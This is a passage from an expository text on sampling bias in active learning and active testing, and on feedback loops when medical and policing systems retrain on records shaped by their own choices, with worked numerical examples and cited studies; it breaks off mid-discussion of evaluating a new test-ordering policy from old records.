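The classifier has to use a single cut-off and call everyone above it ill. A random starting sample of ten patients has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing only people with very low or very high markers. If it does, the first cut-off falls about halfway between these two groups, among the middle patients, and the learner selects the patient nearest to it for labelling. All the patients it selects later are middle patients too, and the cut-off settles between the healthy half and the ill half.

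That cut-off misclassifies all the patients with low markers, so its error is 5%. A cut-off just below the low group would misclassify only the healthy half of the middle group, an error of 2.5%. The learner never finds this better cut-off, even with unlimited labels. The low group is far from the current cut-off, so the classifier's predictions for those patients are high-confidence, and the learner never selects them for labelling. With random labelling, about one label in 20 would come from the low group, and the error would soon become obvious.

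One remedy is to keep track of every cut-off that still fits the labels, instead of only the best one. After the first ten labels, any cut-off between the very low and high groups fits. These cut-offs classify patients with low markers differently, so a learner that requests labels wherever the classifications differ will request them for those patients. With complex models, far too many rules fit the labels to list them all, so practical versions have to track them indirectly.

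### Correcting the error estimate

Sampling bias also distorts estimates of how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases. It gets 1% of the 900 easy cases wrong and 30% of the 100 hard ones, which makes 39 errors and a true error rate of 3.9%. An active learner labels 100 of these cases, 10 easy and 90 hard. On average it finds 0.1 errors among the easy cases and 27 among the hard ones, so the error rate appears to be 27.1%.

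The remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of the chance that the learner would choose that case. An easy case had a 10 in 900 chance, so each labelled easy case counts as 90 cases. A hard case had a 90 in 100 chance, so each one counts as about 1.11. The estimate is now

(0.1 × 90 + 27 × 1.11) ÷ 1,000 = (9 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 3.9%.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction can be exact because the learner sets the probability of choosing each example and therefore knows it. Doctors don't record how likely they were to order a test, so anyone reweighting hospital records has to estimate those probabilities, and the errors in those estimates multiply over a sequence of tests.

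The correction fails for any case that had no chance of selection. If the learner labels only hard cases, the weighted estimate leaves out the nine errors among the easy ones and is 3.0%, whatever the weights. Ordinary uncertainty sampling has this problem because it always picks the most uncertain case, leaving the others no chance. The learner has to choose partly at random for the weights to work.

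Even when the weights are right on average, a single estimate can be far off. In the example, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten easy cases is an error, in which case the estimate is close to 3.0%. There is about a 9% chance that one of them is an error, and because it counts as 90 cases, the estimate jumps to about 12%. The typical error (standard deviation) of the estimate is 2.8 percentage points. With 100 cases picked at random, it would be 1.8 points, so in this example active choice with a perfect correction is less accurate than random choice.

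Labeling 66 easy and 34 hard cases instead would reduce the typical error to 1.2 points. Choosing cases to label for measuring a model is therefore a different task from choosing them for training it.

The same distortion arises when a company has people check only the answers a language model is least confident about. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the review procedure then determines which answers get labeled as correct or incorrect.

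### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built the weights into training. Cases arrive one at a time. For each case, the learner calculates a probability *p* of asking for the label, based on the case and on the labels so far, and then flips a coin with that probability. If it asks, the label gets a weight of 1/*p*. The learner then picks the rule *h* with the lowest weighted loss over the *T* cases seen so far:

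L(h) = (1/T) × Σ (Q/p) × loss of h on the case,

where *Q* is 1 if the learner asked for the label and 0 if it didn't. Since *Q* equals 1 with probability *p*, the average value of *Q*/*p* is 1, and the estimate is right on average for every rule.

This corrects the learner's error in Dasgupta's example. Suppose the learner always requests a label with a probability of at least 10%, even when it is confident. Among 10,000 patients, 500 have low markers, and the learner gets labels for about 50 of them. Each of those counts as ten patients, so the group has its proper weight of about 500 and the learner chooses the better cut-off.

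The guarantee covers any distribution of cases and any finite set of candidate rules, provided that *p* never falls below some minimum, p_min. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted estimate for every rule is within

(√2 ÷ p_min) × √((ln(number of rules) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ T)

of its true loss. As *T* grows the gap shrinks to zero, so the learner ends up with the best rule available. The price is in p_min. With 1,000 rules, 100,000 cases and δ = 5%, the formula gives 1.5 percentage points if the learner asks about every case, but 14.6 points if p_min is 10%. In the worst case, the learner needs up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, or 200 times as many at 10%.

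Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore also proposed setting *p* by how much the surviving rules disagree about a case. If the rules all agree on a case, its label can't help choose between them, so the learner can safely skip it. This method never requires many more labels than ordinary training.

In practice the method did much better than the worst case. It matched a learner trained on every label at telling handwritten 3s from 5s, while using fewer than a third of the labels. A simpler version, with p_min at 10%, used between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard data sets. Its error rate was lower than that of ordinary training on two data sets and slightly higher on the other three. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new guarantees for the method.

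### When the bias helps

Most active learning starts with a fixed pool of cases and never labels the same one twice, so the chances change after every label and simple inverse weights are no longer right. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this setting. If the pool has *N* cases, the budget is *M* labels, and the learner picked its *m*th case with probability *q*, the weight is

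1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

If the learner picks at random, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. Cases that were less likely than that to be picked get a larger weight. The resulting estimate is called LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator.

Using the weights in training gave mixed results. For linear regression, which fits a straight line, the weights helped a lot. Unusual points had pulled the unweighted line away from most of the data, and the weighted line came close to the one that labelling the whole pool would have produced. But for neural networks trained on images of digits and clothes, the weighted models did about as well as the unweighted ones or slightly worse.

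Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low. The sampling bias makes the training error too high, because actively chosen examples are harder than typical ones. In the neural networks the two biases partly cancelled out, so removing only one of them did harm. A straight line can't overfit much, so the sampling bias was nearly the whole problem in that case.

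The bias isn't similarly cancelled out when someone tests a finished model on examples it wasn't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the bias in evaluation, even where correcting it in training isn't worthwhile. Of the 15 most-cited papers they checked on active learning for images with neural networks, two mentioned the bias and none dealt with it.

### Active learning with large models

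The largest recent reduction in training data comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, trained language models to recognise content such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. A language model sorted the ads into clickbait and benign. The system then looked for pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sent those to experts. After five or six rounds, fewer than 500 training examples had replaced about 100,000 that crowdworkers had labelled.

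Cohen's kappa measured agreement with experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the larger of two models, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model's kappa stayed about the same. The gains can't all be credited to active choice, because the chosen examples also had better labels. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41 on the two tasks. A comparison with 500 randomly chosen ads labelled by experts would help separate the two effects, although a sample that small would probably contain fewer than five clickbait ads.

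The evaluation has the problem described above. Krause and Chang split the experts' labels at random into training and test sets, so the test set also consisted of confusing pairs and was about 40% positive. They don't mention reweighting. Suppose a model catches 90% of clickbait and wrongly flags 10% of benign ads. In a test set with 40% clickbait, 86% of its flags would be correct, but in traffic with 1% clickbait, only 8% would be. The model would probably raise fewer false alarms in real traffic, where most benign ads are easier than the ones in the test set, but we can't tell how many fewer from these test results.

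In other work with modern models, actively choosing examples helps much less. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied training on preferences, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the model learns to produce more like it. Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave no consistent gain over choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. Choosing by uncertainty did help one small model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when the pairs were random. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already knows so much that almost any pair of its answers is informative enough. They tried only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

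Gains in ordinary classification can also be modest. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), uncertainty sampling reached an accuracy of 63.4% and random choice 61.9% with the same number of labels. Uncertainty sampling reached 61.6% with three quarters of the labels, so it saved about a quarter of the labelling. People understandably hesitate to set up an active learning system for savings of that size. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology, found that uncertain savings were a main obstacle, as they had been in a survey more than 15 years earlier.

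### Active testing

A random test set would avoid the problem in Google's evaluation, but 1,000 random ads would include fewer than ten clickbait ones. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a method for cases like this. To estimate a finished model's error precisely, the system chooses which test examples to have labelled, then corrects for its choices with LURE weights.

In theory, if the chance of choosing each example were proportional to the model's loss on it, the weighted estimate would be exactly right after a single label. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so a second model, called a surrogate, predicts them. How well active testing works depends mostly on how accurate those predictions are.

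In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, and it needed no further training. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. Across four text classification tasks, the estimate's error was a median of 32% lower than with random testing. They also found a way to estimate the likely error from a single run. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so it is useful but a little overconfident.

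The gain disappears when the surrogate predicts losses badly. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found that random testing beat active testing with LURE on two image classification tasks. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that LURE also failed to beat random testing when language models write out their answers instead of picking a class. The weights cause the problem in both cases. If the surrogate wrongly treats an example as easy, the example has a small chance of being chosen but a large weight if it is, so one surprising label can greatly change the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but someone who can run the test only once may get a result that is far off.

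Researchers have found several ways to limit the weights. Liu and colleagues had a small model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers varied. They picked questions at random within each group, as in the example with easy and hard cases, so no single misjudged question could get a huge weight of its own. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random testing for the same precision. For example, testing GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions took 22 labels instead of 30.

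Ashouritaklimi and colleagues kept the LURE weights but adjusted the losses they multiply. They use a model that takes little compute to predict every label in the pool, and from these they calculate a predicted loss for each example. When the system chooses an example, they subtract from its actual loss the difference between its predicted loss and the pool's average predicted loss. These differences cancel out over the whole pool, so the estimate stays right on average, and the large weights now multiply mostly the part of the loss that the model failed to predict. This method beat random testing on the same image tasks, except in one setting where the two were about equal.

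Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in opinion surveys where a model predicts people's answers and researchers question the people whose answers it is least certain about. When the model was poorly trained, this gave noisier results than questioning people at random. They propose mixing the two methods, in proportions that depend on how well the model's uncertainty matches its actual errors. In large samples, the mixture is never worse than random sampling if those errors are estimated accurately.

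None of these methods protects against wrong labels. In one test by Berrada and colleagues, a strong surrogate did badly on a set of film reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the model under test had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled. Removing the suspect reviews solved the problem, but that was possible only because every review already had a label to check. A hospital that pays for labels one at a time can't do this. In the example with 1,000 cases, a cardiologist who misread a single easy tracing would raise the estimated error rate by nine percentage points.

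## Feedback loops when a system learns from what it chose to observe

Unlike an active learner, hospitals and police forces rarely know how likely they were to make each observation, and they often train new models on whatever their files contain. This creates a feedback loop in which an acquisition policy determines which cases staff examine and what they measure, and developers train the next policy on the resulting records. An error can last through many rounds if the policy steers staff away from the cases that would expose it.

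In ordinary drift, the population itself changes, for example because a new virus arrives or a town's residents get older, and the standard remedy is to retrain on recent data. In a feedback loop, the population can stay the same while the records change, and retraining carries the error into the next policy. Freezing the policy is one way to tell the two apart, because under drift the records keep changing anyway. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the pure loop, in which a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is deployed.

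Drift and feedback loops are easily confused in practice. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, predicted too many cases for several years. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) attributes this to a change in how people searched, which would be drift. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), report that many people blame Google's own recommendations, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. Someone who saw only the growing error couldn't have known which explanation was right.

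### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the gap in the records that makes these loops possible. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them on bail, and the defendants whom judges release are not a random sample. Diagnostic records have the same gap, because test results exist only for patients someone chose to test.

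The unlabelled heart tracings in the active learning example were easier to deal with, because a cardiologist could still read any of them later. If a patient went home untested last year, doctors can now test only the patient's current condition.

Reweighting the records solves only part of the problem, because people who make these decisions often know things that aren't in the records. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical files, but a doctor sees that 200 look unwell and tests only those. If 30% of the 200 are ill and 5% of the other 800 are, the true rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. But the rate among the tested patients is 30%, so a model trained on their results would predict 30% for everyone with that file, and no weights based on the file could correct the error.

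*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes using differences between decision-makers to help fill in missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, which shows how such people behave. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of high-testing and low-testing shifts relied on the same idea. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied it to bail in New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Correcting for the missing outcomes made their algorithms' predictions more accurate, which is good evidence that these gaps in the data distort models in practice. The gaps also affect evaluation because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the available data come from the decisions that a new system is supposed to improve.

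### Groups that nobody examines again

The simplest loop needs only a small sample and a threshold. Suppose a hospital serves two groups of patients, and 10% of each group has a certain disease. The hospital tests 40 people from each group and happens to find four cases in one and two in the other. Its system estimates the rates at 10% and 5%, and recommends testing only in groups with an estimated rate above 8%.

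The group with the 10% estimate keeps getting tests, but the group with the 5% estimate gets none, so its estimate stays at 5% however often developers retrain the system. If 1,000 people from that group come to the hospital each year, the system misses about 100 cases a year, and developers can't see the mistake in its data.

This kind of bad luck is common in small samples. With 40 tests, a group whose true rate is 10% has a 42% chance of showing three cases or fewer, which puts its estimate below the threshold. With 400 tests, the chance of an estimate below the threshold is still about 10%.

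The errors that last are all underestimates. If chance puts a group's estimate at 15%, the hospital tests more of its members and the estimate falls towards 10%. If the estimate is too low, the hospital stops doing the tests that would raise it. A group that starts above the threshold can also drop below it after a run of negative results and stay there.

Careless record-keeping makes this worse. If 960 more people from the neglected group arrive and the software records them all as "no disease found", the group appears to have 2 cases among 1,000 people. Its estimated rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, and even a much lower threshold would no longer restart testing.

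The loop can break if the disease eventually causes symptoms. An untested patient with a blocked artery may come back with a heart attack. But early kidney disease may cause no symptoms for years, and the patient may then go to a different hospital. Doctors who order tests the system advised against also provide some data to correct it, as would deliberate random testing.

The same thing can happen to patients with unusual symptoms within a single group. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates a version that involves medical research. Studies of diagnosed patients shape the accepted description of a disease, which then influences whom doctors diagnose. Suppose half of the people with a disease have its textbook symptom, and doctors find 80% of those people but only 20% of the others. Then 80% of diagnosed patients have the symptom, compared with 50% of all people with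 the disease. A model trained on the diagnosed cases would give the symptom too much weight, as the emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study did with chest pain.

### Looking creates findings

A group looks sicker when more of its members are examined. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a harmless lump in the thyroid gland. If a system scans 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, the records show lumps in 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model that learned from diagnoses per person would estimate a tenfold difference in risk where there was none, and would recommend even more scans for the group that already gets most of them.

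Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the feedback loop mathematically, distinguishing incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" uses a model with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crime in area A, and black balls represent recorded crime in area B. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn. Each crime recorded in an area therefore makes the officer more likely to be sent there again.

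If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Starting with 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share of red is 60% on average. The system never learns that the areas have the same crime rate, and past policing determines where future patrols go.

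If the two areas' crime rates differ at all and only discovered incidents count, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them. When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls, so its share rises. Once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies 54.8% of the new balls. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of patrols, so the process can only settle at 100%.

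This could take a very long time when the rates are so close. On average, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power of 1.1. If the two counts started equal, A's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before B got 90% of the patrols. In any real city, the starting records would affect the split of patrols far more than this runaway growth would. The process is much faster when the difference in rates is larger and old records expire, as they do in software that trains only on recent months.

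Ensign and colleagues simulated that case with estimates of daily drug use in Oakland, California, and a 1% chance each day that each ball would disappear. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, where the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Splitting patrols in proportion to these rates would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them there.

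Reports from residents weaken the effect because they arrive no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* puts the busier Oakland area at 59.9% instead of 56.7%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B settles at 53.6% instead of 52.4%. These errors are small, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues doubt that assumption, and reporting varies by area and type of crime.

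One proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents before they reach the software. If area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The chance that a day's patrol goes to A and its record is kept is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates rather than the patrols. The principle is the same as weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

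When patrols are split 90:10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the correction discards 82% of all discoveries. It also can't help an area that is never patrolled. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right value. With it, the split was noisy but stayed around the right value.

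### The Oakland simulation

The drug-use estimates came from Lum and Isaac's earlier simulation. They wanted to compare police records with actual drug crime, which nobody records in full. So they estimated drug use by combining a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey that asks about drug use. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

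Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm's choices didn't change the data, so this part of the simulation contains no feedback. It shows how a model passes on a bias already in the records.

To simulate feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what could happen if patrols find more crime, but not how fast it would happen in a real city.

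One objection to the survey-based estimates is that they locate drug users at home, while arrests may happen anywhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that a person's home is a reasonable guide to where that offence happens. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates, because extra discoveries in targeted places would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative.

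### When a test order stops meaning illness

In hospital records, a doctor's order for a test is itself informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, having an order in the record was associated with the chance of being alive three years later, whatever the result. Most of these orders were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including orders for cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

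The timing of a test order can predict survival better than the test's result. Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Patients with normal results at 4 am fared worse because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Timing was more useful than the result for 118 of the 174 tests that improved predictions.

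In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the term "informative presence" for cases where the existence of a measurement gives information about the patient's health. They reviewed 36 articles on how prediction models can use this information. The most common method was to add a variable for whether a measurement was taken, or how often. They recommend considering such methods, which often improve predictions, but warn that the models may not work in places with different measurement protocols.

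Handing the orders to an AI system is a large change of protocol. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection, and doctors order a certain test for 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. A patient with an order then has a

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47%

chance of infection, and a patient without one has a 2.4% chance. A model trained on these records would learn both figures. If the hospital then installs software that orders the test for everyone on admission, the true chance for a patient with an order is 10%, but the model still estimates 47% until the result arrives.

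The problem is worse if the same model places the orders. If the model estimates a 10% risk and orders the test, that order enters the patient's record. When the model next processes the record, it counts its own order as if a worried doctor had placed it and raises its estimate to 47%, with no new evidence about the patient. If the model orders nothing, it later estimates the risk at only 2.4%, which makes a later test less likely.

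Retraining can remove the mistaken weight on orders if the records distinguish the software's orders from the doctors'. If they don't, the new model learns an average of what the two kinds of order mean, and that average shifts whenever the hospital changes how many of the decisions the software makes. Even a perfect fix would not recover the information in a doctor's order at 4 am, which reflected a judgement about the patient that nobody wrote down.

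### Predictions that change the outcome

In the loops described so far, a system's choices distort the records even if they don't affect anyone's health. A self-fulfilling prediction, by contrast, changes a patient's treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome. The records are then accurate about what happened but misleading about what would have happened with other care.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. Suppose doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, because it is scarce and can cause serious complications. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the doctors withhold ECMO and the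 patient dies.

The same happens to similar patients over the next five years. When developers retrain the model on those deaths, its prediction falls from 9% to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the model can't learn this because none of these patients received it. This example is hypothetical, but each step is plausible.

More tests wouldn't correct this model. The hospital in the neglected-group example could test some people and discover that 10% were ill. But to find out whether ECMO would help the transplant patients, doctors would have to give it to some of them, which makes the problem much harder to solve ethically.

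The difficulty is greatest for patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main cause of death after the first day is the withdrawal of life support, which doctors often base on a poor prognosis. One established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. Among 1,000 patients who would recover with continued care, it would wrongly predict a poor outcome for 77. If doctors withdrew life support from all 77, the patients would die and their records would show the predictions as correct.

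A better test would then look worse, because if it correctly identified those 77 patients as able to recover, researchers comparing it with the recorded outcomes would count 77 errors. Mertens and colleagues point out that this happens even if the treating doctors never see the new test's results, because the old test still determines who dies. They don't suggest that doctors should simply continue treatment to check a credible prediction of a very poor outcome, since that may be cruel.

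Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond in time, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model on those outcomes might switch it off even though it was helping doctors save lives.

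### When repeated retraining settles

Suppose patients with certain signs of sepsis have a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, early treatment halves that risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so the doctors treat these patients and the observed risk is 20%. A model retrained on these patients predicts 20%, so the doctors stop treating and the risk returns to 40%. The predictions keep alternating between 40% and 20% with each retraining, and half the time patients miss an effective treatment.

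A more gradual response can let the predictions settle. Suppose doctors treat more intensively as the predicted risk rises, so that the observed risk is 40% minus half the predicted risk. Successive models predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, gradually approaching 26.7%. At that value, the prediction matches the observed risk, so retraining no longer changes it.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using them. Each round of retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

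θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average loss of θ′ on D(θ).

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the gradual sepsis example this factor is a half, so ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The sharp threshold at 30% breaks the condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large jump in the outcome.

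A stable model can still be wrong about what matters. The 26.7% figure is correct for patients who receive the usual treatment, but a doctor who took it for the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk, which is 40%. In the ECMO example, the prediction of 0% is also stable and matches every recorded outcome. The 5% estimate for the group that nobody tests is stable too, because retraining on the same 40 results always returns it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a model is stable when the data it produces can't show any other model to be better.

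A stable model can have a higher prediction error than other models the hospital could have deployed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best one under certain conditions, including that the data change only weakly in response to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce, and ordinary retraining converges to that model.

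*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad family of learning algorithms achieves a form of stability without any assumptions about how people respond to predictions. Finding natural settings in which stable models are also the best ones remains an open problem. So when a hospital's model stops changing, the hospital shouldn't treat that as evidence that the model is right.

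### Simulated retraining in hospitals

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how retraining might affect a model that predicts death in intensive care, using the records of 31,269 patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, assuming the patient would have received only comfort care. Because the feedback comes from treatment decisions, the simulation tests self-fulfilling predictions rather than the effects of choosing what to observe.

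Such errors can build up quickly. In one experiment, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 900 would survive, it would wrongly predict death for 180. Recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280 if clinicians trusted every prediction, or to 190 if they trusted half.

The researchers reset the model's alarm threshold after each update to keep the false positive rate at its original level, but this offers limited protection because the data now record some survivors as deaths. Suppose a retrained model learned the new labels perfectly and engineers set its threshold using only the new data. It would predict death for patients like the 180 survivors wrongly recorded as deaths, plus 20% of the 720 survivors recorded correctly. That makes 324 of the 900 survivors, a real false positive rate of 36%. In the simulation, the rate rose more slowly at first,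 partly because the researchers also used the original, correct data to set the threshold.

Adam and colleagues found that when clinicians fully trusted the model, its false positive rate kept rising with more updates. The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed over the same updates, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem. The effect was considerably smaller when clinicians were more sceptical.

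The simulation also shows how following advice about drift can make a model worse when there is a feedback loop. Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained once on the earliest records, but with the loop it did worse. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended retraining on only the past year's data, because models retrained this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. With the loop, this was one of the worst methods, while keeping the original data in the training set slowed the damage.

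The size of these effects depends on the harsh assumption that every trusted false prediction of death kills the patient. Real clinicians would often notice that a patient was recovering and change course. But the basic result doesn't depend on this assumption, since even a small share of deaths caused this way would push the next model in the same direction. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) again warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

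Successful models can also distort the data used for later training. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which retraining could make a model worse because treatment had changed the link between patients' signs and their outcomes. The same problem can affect other models. Suppose patients with certain signs of sepsis have a 30% risk of death, which falls to 10% when a sepsis model prompts early treatment. A separate model trained on these patients' outcomes to predict death will learn that the signs mean a 10% risk. If the hospital later switches off the sepsis model, the new model will still predict 10% when the risk has returned to 30%.

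### Evidence from working systems

Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac, and Adam and colleagues all followed the complete loop, from a model's output to the records and back to the model's next output, only in simulation. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* stated in 2018 that such loops had been observed in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. The policing evidence is weaker than that suggests. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in 2021 that the Oakland study didn't use any predictions PredPol had actually made for a police force, and that there had been few independent studies of such software because the companies hadn't published their raw data.

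Studies of real records provide better evidence for the separate steps of these loops. They include Agniel and colleagues' work on test orders, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's on untested patients, and Arnold and colleagues' on missing outcomes. These studies make the loops plausible in working systems, but they don't measure how fast an error would grow after a hospital starts retraining its system, or how often doctors and returning patients would correct the error first.

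To measure that, a hospital would have to keep every version of its model and record whether a doctor or the software ordered each test. It would also need to find out what happened to the patients the software left untested, including those who later fell ill and sought care elsewhere.

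## Estimating performance from records made under another policy

Before a hospital adopts a new acquisition policy, it needs to know how many misdiagnoses and tests the policy would lead to. The easiest evidence to get is the hospital's old records, but doctors chose the tests in those records. Suppose the new policy requires an angiogram after every raised troponin result. If a patient's doctor never ordered one, the file doesn't contain the result the policy would have used, so nobody can check what the diagnosis would have been under the policy.

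Von Kleist and colleagues call this problem active feature acquisition performance evaluation. The recorded policy is what the doctors did when they produced the records. The target policy is the new one, and the aim is to estimate its average misdiagnosis and testing costs. The method doesn't depend on how the target policy works, so the policy could be a page of rules or a trained network. Von Kleist and colleagues assume that the records include the correct diagnosis for every patient, even those who had few tests, so only test results are missing. In real records, the diagnosis is often missing too.

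### Two assumptions and what each one permits

The estimates depend on two assumptions. "No direct effect" means that testing doesn't itself change the patient's condition. "No unobserved confounding" means that the doctors chose tests based only on facts in the records.

Suppose 1,000 patients with chest pain have identical files, and doctors give 200 of them an angiogram. The next day 40 of those 200 (20%) have a low blood count, compared with 40 of the other 800 (5%). How many low blood counts should the hospital expect if a new policy orders an angiogram for everyone?

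If the doctors' choices depended only on recorded facts, the 200 are a fair sample of the 1,000. The angiogram itself must then explain the difference, presumably by causing bleeding, and about 200 patients would have low blood counts under the new policy. If the angiogram has no effect on the patient, the doctors must have picked out patients who looked pale, and the same 80 people would have low counts under the new policy.

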